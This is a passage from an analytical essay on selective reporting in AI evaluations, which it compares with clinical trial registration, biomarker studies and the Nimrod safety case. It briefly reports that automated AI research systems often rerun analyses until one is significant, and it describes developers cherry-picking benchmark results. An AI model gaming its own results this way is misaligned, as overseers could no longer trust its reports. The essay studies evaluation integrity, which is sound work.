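The website's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it enters many versions and keeps the highest score. If the ranges of roughly 20 points either way are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

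The two sides also disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. A small gain is plausible on a heavily used leaderboard because more votes leave less noise to exploit. LMArena plans to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

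New votes correct the score of the version that the company publishes, but they don't reveal the scores it withheld. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena for not addressing this. The withheld scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing.

Fresh votes also don't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview and adds that LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. If his account is right, no single model produced all the published scores. A developer could mislead people about safety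 in the same way by testing one version for dangerous abilities and another for good behaviour.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much a researcher can change a conclusion by choosing the model and prompt that label the data. They had 18 language models perform 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using five to seven prompts for each task. One task was to judge whether a sentence in a party manifesto leans left or right. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos lean further right than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

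At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. For 98.1% of the real differences, some combination made the difference disappear, and for 68.3% some combination reversed it. These figures describe what someone deliberately seeking a false result could do with at least 90 combinations to choose from. A researcher who picked a reasonable combination at random would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested, and half the time with the smallest. When a result was close to the significance threshold, the error rate approached 70%.

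The models in that study, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may label more accurately. But safety teams also use language models to decide whether an answer was harmful or a refusal genuine, so they face the same temptation to change the judge. One way to check a suspicious result is to repeat the analysis with a different model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried set-ups that had produced a false result on one model and found that about 73% failed to produce it on the next. They also cite evidence that automated AI research systems often try analyses until one gives a significant result, even when nobody has told them to. Such systems can try hundreds of set-ups with little effort, which makes the number of hidden tries harder to guess.

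Selection in public announcements is harder to prove, since outsiders rarely see what a company left out. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists 231 benchmarks from announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Even the most popular, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements that gave any results.

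This pattern makes it easy to hide a bad score, but it doesn't show that anyone did. Developers also drop tests that have become too easy and add tests for new abilities. Baack and colleagues did not include system cards in their study, but Carro and colleagues looked at them and found little explanation of how developers had chosen their tests.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes an older but clearer case, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when it reasoned step by step, and compared this with the scores of models that had answered directly. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning in a caption but did not make clear that the other models had been tested without it.

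Tests by Epoch AI also suggest that developers report individual scores honestly. Epoch AI ran eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found no statistically significant differences from the published scores. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 69.8% according to Meta and 67% in Epoch AI's test. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven were about 1.1 points higher, which is too small a difference to mean much when each of Epoch AI's scores has a standard error of two to three points.

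That check covers one popular test and one model from each developer. It suggests readers can usually believe a published number, but it doesn't show whether the developer withheld others.

### Using the same test again and again

Machine learning researchers have long worried about a related kind of selection, in which the test stays the same and people choose among models. Repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its score on one held-out test risks overfitting to that test. For years, researchers compared image-recognition systems on the same photographs from the ImageNet collection, and many expected the scores to be badly inflated.

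For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If models had been fitting the old test images, later gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new test. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder.

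*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants can check their progress repeatedly against one part of the test data, but their final rank depends on another part that the organisers use only once. A large gap between the two scores would mean that contestants had overfitted to the first part. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise describes the two scores as generally moving together, although with considerable variation.

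So reusing a test did much less harm than people had feared, at least in the years before large language models. But this is only limited reassurance about safety claims. On Kaggle, everyone faced the same test and no contestant could choose which result the organisers published. In the ImageNet study, models' scores changed a lot even though their ranking did not, and safety thresholds usually apply to scores. The invented model Heron completed 16% of its break-in tasks, below the limit of 20%, but could have exceeded that limit on slightly easier tasks built by the same method.

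Later work on language models is more mixed. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems, to match a widely used older set. According to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, and those more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to drop further. The most advanced models showed little overfitting.

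Models can become familiar with a test even when users constantly add new questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions people put to Chatbot Arena in December 2024 were repeated exactly in January. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. The experiment still shows how much a developer can gain on a fixed test by training on similar questions.

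### What statistics can repair

The oldest correction for running several tests is to set a stricter threshold for each one. Under the Bonferroni correction, a researcher who wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive in *k* tests sets the threshold for each at 5% / *k*. With five tests, the threshold is 1%, and the formula above gives a total risk of 4.9%. The method works even when the tests overlap, but the researcher has to know *k*. Someone who ran one analysis and might have run 31 others has no obvious value of *k* to use.

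In safety testing, correcting for multiple tests can also favour the developer, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes missing a real danger more likely. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI compared people working with and without the model on five stages of making a biological weapon. According to Chan, experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five stages and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, made the threshold for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to a single task and that the combined improvement was significant for experts. Chan's analysis also came after the results, but it rests on the fact that a weapon requires every stage, which would have justified the same analysis beforehand.

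Reusing a test raises a different problem, because each new model may depend on the scores of earlier ones. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each set will score very close to 50%. They can then reverse all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, and answer each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test but about 50% on any new one. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that the usual theory of held-out tests does not hold when a test is used repeatedly and earlier scores shape later submissions, and offers a safer way to run a leaderboard.

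Another method, the reusable holdout, limits how much each score reveals about hidden data. The analyst develops a model on one set of data, and a program keeps a second set hidden. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the model's results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the score on the first set, which the analyst could already see. If they differ, it returns the model's score on the hidden set with random noise added. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers before the analyst needs new data.

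This protection works only if every request goes through the program and there is plenty of data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that even the method in *The Ladder* could overfit severely when the sample was small. Tests of dangerous abilities are often very small. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench, for example, used 20 software flaws.

E-values limit the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, even when researchers look at the results before deciding whether to continue. An e-value is a score of zero or more whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. We can think of it as the money someone has after starting with one dollar and betting against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, however long the betting continues.

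Suppose a team wants to rule out that a model misbehaves in 5% of runs or more. It bets on a rate of 1% and starts with a score of 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042, and each bad run multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01 / 0.05) = 1

and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. After 73 clean runs in a row the score passes 20, and the team can reject the 5% rate with at most a 5% risk of error. If one run goes badly, it needs 112 clean ones. The team may check the score after every run, stop for a month, or ask another laboratory to continue from the same total. It may even change its bet as it learns more, as long as it fixes each bet before the run concerned.

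An ordinary test would need only 59 clean runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, but the team would have to choose that number beforehand and accept the result. If it instead discarded each batch of 59 that contained a bad run and started again, a model that misbehaves 5% of the time would produce a clean batch within ten attempts about 39% of the time. The team needs the extra 14 runs if it wants to be able to keep looking.

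The guarantee covers a complete sequence of bets. If a team starts 20 separate sequences on a model with a 5% rate, the chance that at least one reaches a score of 20 can be as high as 64%, and the team could publish only that one. If it discloses all 20 sequences, a reader can divide the best score by 20 and still have a valid e-value, but a score of 20 then becomes 1, which is no evidence.

No statistical method can make this adjustment if the developer doesn't disclose the other tests. In the example of the dangerous and safe models, the developer who planned one test and the developer who hid four other results published the same announcement. Any correction based only on the announcement must give both the same odds, although the right odds are 3.2 to 1 for the first and 1.2 to 1 for the second. A reader who thinks the two practices are equally common could estimate about 1.7 to 1, but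 that figure depends on a guess about the developer's habits. If the developer publishes the other four results a year later, the reader no longer has to guess, and any failures among them count as much as they would have at release.

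## When does medicine accept an analysis planned after the trial?

A clinical trial typically measures a dozen or more things, so researchers who hope for a good result have many places to look for one. Medicine's main safeguard is a public register where researchers list, before a trial begins, the outcomes they will use to judge the treatment. The primary outcome decides whether the treatment counts as a success, and there are usually several secondary ones. The entry gives readers the dated plan that defenders of preregistration ask for. A 1997 US law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov, and soon after 2001 many major journals began to require registration in advance.

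### What registration changed

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials from before and after this change. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body, funded all of the trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, while none of the earlier teams had.

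Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing the primary outcome after they know the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome. That would be 48% to 56%, almost the old rate.

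Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. A new drug is less likely to show a benefit against an effective treatment than against a placebo, but researchers used placebos about as often in both periods (60% of trials before 2000 and 64% after). Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which, if anything, should have made positive results more common. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving new treatments less to add, and NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of its trials. None of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect.

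A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. That rate is about halfway between the two figures for heart trials.

Many of the later heart trials were also registered late. By the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 12 of the 25 were first funded before 1997, so they were already under way when Congress created the register. If registration did reduce the number of successes, it probably did so even in trials that had already enrolled patients. A plan can still restrain researchers at that stage if they have not yet seen the results.

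A register does little good if nobody compares it with the published papers. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correction. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial.

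COMPare did not count a changed outcome as an error if the researchers declared the change. It took this rule from CONSORT, a reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome after a trial starts if they report and explain the change. Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule in their own study, reporting that they had added two outcomes after writing the protocol. In the trials they checked, researchers had declared only about one new outcome in seven.

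Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes are sometimes badly chosen, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, but CONSORT already allows for that. If authors don't disclose a change, readers cannot judge whether it was sensible or merely convenient. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial, and 38 of the 67 trials had no public protocol from before they began.

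Goldacre and colleagues counted undeclared changes but did not measure how many made the treatment look better. They cite an earlier review that found eight studies of that question, in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

### Aspirin and the star signs

Researchers can also search a trial's patients for a group in which the treatment worked or failed. The standard warning against this comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for heart attacks. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports that doctors at 417 hospitals enrolled 17,187 patients. About half received daily aspirin for a month and the rest received a placebo. Over the first five weeks, 804 patients died with aspirin and 1,016 with placebo, according to a table from EBCTCG, an Oxford-based group that combines the results of cancer trials. A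 difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

*The Lancet* wanted to print a table of results for different types of patient. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that the first line divided the patients by star sign. Among Libras and Geminis, 150 patients died with aspirin and 147 with placebo, so aspirin appeared not to help them, and perhaps even to harm them slightly. That leaves 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 with placebo among everyone else.

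Chance easily produces such exceptions. Suppose aspirin works equally well for everyone and the patients divide evenly among the twelve signs. Each sign would then have about 67 deaths with aspirin and 85 with placebo, and random variation would erase that gap in any given sign roughly 7% of the time. Across all twelve signs, the chance that aspirin seems useless in at least one is a little better than even.

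No doctor would withhold aspirin from patients because they were born under Gemini, but the same result in patients over 70 or with diabetes might have looked like a discovery. The star-sign analysis also shows that dividing the data can hide a real effect as easily as it can produce a false one. Someone who wants a test of an AI model to find nothing could divide the results in the same way, since a danger that is clear overall may not appear in some of the parts.

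### New questions for old tissue

Cancer researchers cannot always plan an analysis before the trial. They often want to know whether a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumour, predicts which patients a drug will help, but they may not discover the marker until the drug's main trials are over. A new trial may take too long. TAILORx and MINDACT, two trials of gene tests for breast cancer, each needed thousands of patients and nearly a decade before the first results, by which time the tests might have been obsolete. A new trial may also require doctors to withhold a treatment that has become standard. But tumour samples from the finished trials may still be in storage, much as an AI developer may have kept the transcripts of old test runs.

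*Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* (Simon, Paik and Hayes, 2009) sets out four conditions under which researchers can rely on archived samples. The paper's term for this kind of study is "prospective–retrospective".

The first condition is a suitable trial with enough stored patient samples. To find out whether a marker predicts who benefits from a drug, researchers generally need a trial that assigned the drug at random, so that they can compare treated and untreated patients both with and without the marker. The patients with usable samples must also resemble the rest of the trial's patients. If surgeons could store tissue only from large tumours, for instance, the results might not apply to small ones. Simon and colleagues suggest samples from at least two-thirds of the patients as a rough guide, though they say no single minimum suits every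 study.

Second, the laboratory test has to work on stored material. Tissue that has spent years in a wax block, or has been frozen and thawed several times, may give a different reading from a fresh sample, so researchers need to show beforehand that readings from stored and fresh samples agree. The staff who run the test should not know which treatment a patient received or what happened to the patient, because knowing could influence how they read an unclear sample.

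Third, the researchers have to write a complete plan before testing any of the stored samples. The plan covers one marker and states exactly how to score it, including the cut-off between a positive and a negative result. If the test combines many genes, the plan fixes the weight of each. The idea that the marker matters must also come from results outside the trial. Otherwise the researchers would have to account for every other marker they might have chosen.

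Last, they have to confirm the result with samples from a separate but similar trial, using the same or a closely similar test and the same outcome. If dozens of teams each test a different marker on the same collection of tissue, some markers will appear to work by chance, even though each team planned only one analysis. The original researchers also chose the number of patients needed to test the drug, which is often too few to show that it works better in one group than in another.

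Hayes had already seen a finding fail at this last step. He and other researchers had analysed nearly 1,500 stored specimens from a randomised trial and reported that paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, did not seem to help one large group of women with breast cancer. These women's tumours had spread to the lymph nodes and had receptors for oestrogen, but tested negative for a protein called HER2. A separate trial of similar design did not confirm the finding. Doctors who had acted on the first study alone might have withheld a useful drug from these women.

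Simon and colleagues also revised the scale that cancer specialists use to grade evidence about markers. Level I is the highest grade, and ideally doctors would adopt a new test only on Level I evidence.

| Where the evidence comes from | Confirmation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A trial designed to test the marker | None needed | I |
| Stored samples from an earlier trial, with a written plan | At least one consistent study | I |
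| The same | None, or conflicting results | II |
| Samples from a patient registry, with treatment left to doctors | Two or more consistent studies | II |
| The same | Fewer, or conflicting results | III |
| Whatever samples happen to be available | Makes no difference | IV or V |

The original 1996 version of the scale ranked no retrospective study above level II. The revision lets two good studies planned after a trial count for as much as one trial designed for the purpose. It makes no such allowance for studies of samples that happened to be in storage. Simon and colleagues describe such samples as the most common source of published marker studies. These studies never justify using a marker to guide treatment, however many of them agree.

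The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) guideline *Breast Cancer Biomarkers* repeats the proposal's four conditions almost word for word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the approach as common practice in *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies*.

### The panitumumab trials

The best-known success of this approach involves panitumumab, an antibody used to treat colorectal cancer. It blocks a receptor through which cells receive signals to grow. Inside the cell, a protein made by the gene KRAS passes those signals on. Some mutations leave this protein permanently switched on, so the cell may keep growing even if the drug blocks the receptor. The most common of these mutations are in a part of the gene called exon 2, and 30% to 45% of colorectal tumours have one.

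In trial 20020408, researchers randomly assigned patients with advanced colorectal cancer to panitumumab with supportive care or to supportive care alone. The trial did not show that the drug prolonged life, probably because 76% of the comparison group later switched to panitumumab, as the protocol allowed.

Meanwhile, smaller studies suggested that drugs of this type worked only in tumours with unmutated KRAS. Researchers went back to tissue from the trial and tested exon 2 of the gene. In patients without a mutation there, panitumumab clearly delayed the growth of the cancer. At any given time, their disease was worsening, or they were dying, at 45% of the rate in the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.45). Patients with a mutation did significantly worse. Two further randomised trials, PRIME and 20050181, which combined panitumumab with chemotherapy, confirmed the pattern.

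After the trial failed to show longer survival, researchers divided the patients into groups and found that the drug worked in one of them. This looks similar to the star-sign analysis, but the researchers had a reason for the division before they opened the archive, based on the biology of the receptor and on other patients. They also did not have twelve groups to choose from, and the result held up in new trials.

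It later seemed that other mutations, in exons 3 and 4 of KRAS and in a related gene called NRAS, also made the drug useless. About 15% of the tumours without an exon 2 mutation had one of these. Researchers went back to the stored tissue from all three trials and tested it for the whole set, known as RAS mutations.

Kim, Elme and colleagues (2016) report in *A phase 3 trial evaluating panitumumab plus best supportive care* that hospitals had collected the tissue before patients were assigned to a treatment. Statisticians completed their plans before anyone knew which tumours had the extra mutations, and the laboratories did not know which patients had received panitumumab or how they had fared. The researchers could classify the tumours of 75% of patients in 20020408, 90% in PRIME and 85% in 20050181, more than two-thirds in each trial.

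Still, none of the three trials had the wider RAS test in its original protocol, and Kim and colleagues accepted that some bias might remain. Their own trial, 20100007, had the test in its protocol, which listed the other mutations to look for and fixed the order of the statistical tests. The protocol also barred patients in the comparison group from switching to panitumumab during the study. Between November 2011 and July 2013, the trial enrolled 377 patients whose tumours had no mutation in exon 2 of KRAS. The laboratory could classify 324 of the tumours (86%), of which 270 had no RAS mutation and 54 had one.

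| | 20020408: test added after the trial | 20100007: test in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio, no mutation in KRAS exon 2 | 0.45 (0.34–0.59) | 0.51 (0.41–0.64) |
| Hazard ratio, no mutation in RAS | 0.39 (0.27–0.56) | 0.46 (0.35–0.59) |
| Patients with tumours classified for RAS | 75% | 86% |

The hazard ratios are for worsening disease or death, with 95% intervals in brackets. The drug looks slightly less effective in the planned study, but the difference between 0.39 and 0.46 could easily be due to chance. In both studies, the benefit was a little larger after researchers excluded patients with the extra mutations. Because too few patients in 20100007 switched treatment to obscure the drug's effect on survival, Kim and colleagues could also show that it prolonged life. Patients without RAS mutations typically lived 10.0 months with panitumumab and 6.9 months without it.

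The case for the wider test depends mainly on the 54 patients who had one of the extra mutations. Panitumumab did not measurably delay the worsening of their disease (hazard ratio 1.03, interval 0.56 to 1.90), and no tumour in either treatment group shrank enough to count as a response. The interval is wide, but it excludes a benefit as large as the one found in the other patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.46. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a difference this large between the hazard ratios would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the mutations made no difference to the drug's effect.

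Among the 54 patients, the ratio for survival was 0.99, with an interval from 0.49 to 2.00, so the drug could have halved or doubled their death rate. Kim and colleagues wrote that their trial "definitively confirms" that patients with RAS mutations do not benefit, which is too strong a claim to base on 54 patients alone. It is convincing because the results of the three earlier trials also suggested no benefit, so here the late analyses and the planned one support each other.

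### Trials rebuilt from insurance claims

People cite the panitumumab trials because the late analysis turned out to be right, so they don't show how often late analyses are right. A project called RCT-DUPLICATE tried a fairer test, though with much weaker data. Its researchers used American insurance claims to try to reproduce the results of 32 randomised trials of medicines. The claims show what doctors diagnosed and prescribed, but nobody collected them for research, and doctors and patients had chosen the treatments themselves.

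Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) report the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, the team searched the records for people who met the trial's entry rules and had just started one of the drugs. It then matched users of the two drugs on more than a hundred characteristics, such as age, illnesses and earlier prescriptions. The team registered a full protocol for every study before comparing how patients on the two drugs had fared. It also checked 35 outcomes for which it already knew roughly what to expect, and 29 matched expectations.

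Across the trials, the correlation between the original results and the reproductions was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 24 of the 32 trials, the two matched at least partly on statistical significance. That is a good result, but the team had picked trials that it thought insurance data could reproduce.

Agreement depended heavily on how closely the team could imitate the trial. Wang and Schneeweiss divided the trials into 16 that they had imitated closely and 16 whose imitations lacked some important feature.

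| | Correlation with the trials | Agreed about significance |
|---|---|---|
| Close imitations | 0.93 | 15 of 16 |
| Looser imitations | 0.53 | 9 of 16 |

One of the looser imitations was of SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug. The trial compared the drug with a placebo and found no effect on cardiovascular events, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the team used people starting an older and much cheaper type of drug as the comparison group. In the raw data, the hazard ratio for users of the new drug was 0.65, which would be a large benefit. Matching moved it to 0.81, roughly halfway to the trial's result. Wang and Schneeweiss suspected that the remaining gap was due to social and economic differences between the two groups, which insurance claims record poorly.

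The comparison with IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, failed in a different way. The treatment reduced flare-ups in the trial, with a ratio of 0.85, but seemed to increase them in the insurance data, with a ratio of 1.13. Both results were statistically significant. Patients had to stop their existing maintenance treatment when the trial began, which doctors would seldom ask of them in ordinary practice, so the two studies measured somewhat different effects.

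Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three features accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance. In some trials, patients began treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record individual drugs. Other trials, like IMPACT, made patients stop an earlier treatment. Some tested drugs that take a long time to work, which many patients in ordinary practice stop taking too soon. Heyard and colleagues called this analysis exploratory. They compared 1,024 possible combinations of features using 29 pairs of studies, so some of the fit is probably luck.

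Wang and Schneeweiss said openly that they had divided the imitations into close and loose ones only after seeing what difficulties arose. The division might not have held up elsewhere, but other researchers have since tested it. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies and applied the same criteria, fixed beforehand. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close imitations. The confirmation is not wholly independent, because 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE, but the pattern is the same in a much more varied collection.

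Nearly all these researchers could look up the trial's answer first, which a drug regulator facing a new question could not do. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so nobody can rule out that some teams adjusted their methods until the results matched, or left failures unpublished. RCT-DUPLICATE did predict the results of two trials that were still running, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, and both predictions agreed with the eventual results. Neither was a hard test, however. The PRONOUNCE trial's own interval, for example, ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any reasonable forecast would have fallen inside it.

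The RCT-DUPLICATE team registered every protocol in advance, while the researchers behind the first KRAS analysis were asking a question that the original trial had not been designed to answer. But the panitumumab trials had assigned the drug at random, and hospitals had stored the tissue before assignment, so the samples could not depend on the treatment or on how well it worked. RCT-DUPLICATE's insurance records did not show which drugs patients received in hospital or everything that had led doctors to prefer one drug to another, and more careful planning could not recover that information.

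## What happened when safety cases were written for systems already in service?

Engineers who judge the safety of an old machine also depend on records kept for other purposes. From the 1990s, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) required safety cases for its ships and submarines, and in September 2002 new regulations required them for military aircraft. Many were already decades old. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had been flying the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, since 1969. The people who wrote its safety case had much the same task as AI companies that write risk reports on models they have already released.

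### The Nimrod safety case

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the loss of Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew had a fire warning. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, but an RAF board of inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air.

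The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The MOD's Nimrod team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few of the staff at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed.

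Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the review's executive summary, they came to treat the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air pipes, was both. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD team signed it off too, then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

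The safety case had therefore listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230. The review concludes that if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, the hazard would have been dealt with and the aircraft would not have been lost. Haddon-Cave was writing after the accident, so he knew which hazard to look for. But anyone who read the reports in 2004 could have seen that 40% of the hazards were still open.

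Haddon-Cave's review described the aircraft's safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Staff searched for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases generally and called them self-fulfilling prophecies. Safety cases for older aircraft often described the original design and ignored decades of wear.

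He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case someone should have written when the system was new. They advised engineers to start with the hazards people face when using the system today, check whether the existing controls work, and decide what to repair first. In the resulting document, engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify any that are not.

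The review made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them. The review advised the MOD to keep safety cases but to write them itself, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one short document, kept up to date throughout its life. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety, but the MOD's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case".

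Critics of the review object mainly to whom it blamed. It singled out ten people, five from the MOD, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an article on a critic's website, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the decline in the MOD's safety work from 1998 and disregarded evidence that it began with a policy developed in 1987. Another article on the site, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says that the people he named had no right of reply, and describes three successive cuts of 28% in the budget for keeping aircraft airworthy, beginning in 1991.

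If the critic is right, some of those ten people took the blame for their predecessors' decisions. George Baber, who led the MOD's Nimrod team, should have inherited an up-to-date safety case but had to commission one instead. The safety case was still flawed, and Army Technology reported that Baber told the inquest the hazard assessment had contained mistakes. BAE Systems told reporters that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in its own work and apologised.

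### What a clean record can prove

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is a careless version of an argument that engineers call "proven in use". If a system has run for a long time without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is probably low, and the longer the record, the lower the rate is likely to be.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

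(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. If one of the 1,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.47%.

*Putting the Safety Case to Work* (Brookes, 2007) reports that the Royal Navy had nearly 600 boat-years of experience with nuclear submarines by 2007. For any kind of accident that had never happened in that time, the upper bound on its rate is 3/600, or 0.5% per submarine per year. The navy had 14 such submarines in service, so even after more than four decades at sea, its record could not rule out an accident of that kind about every 14 years.

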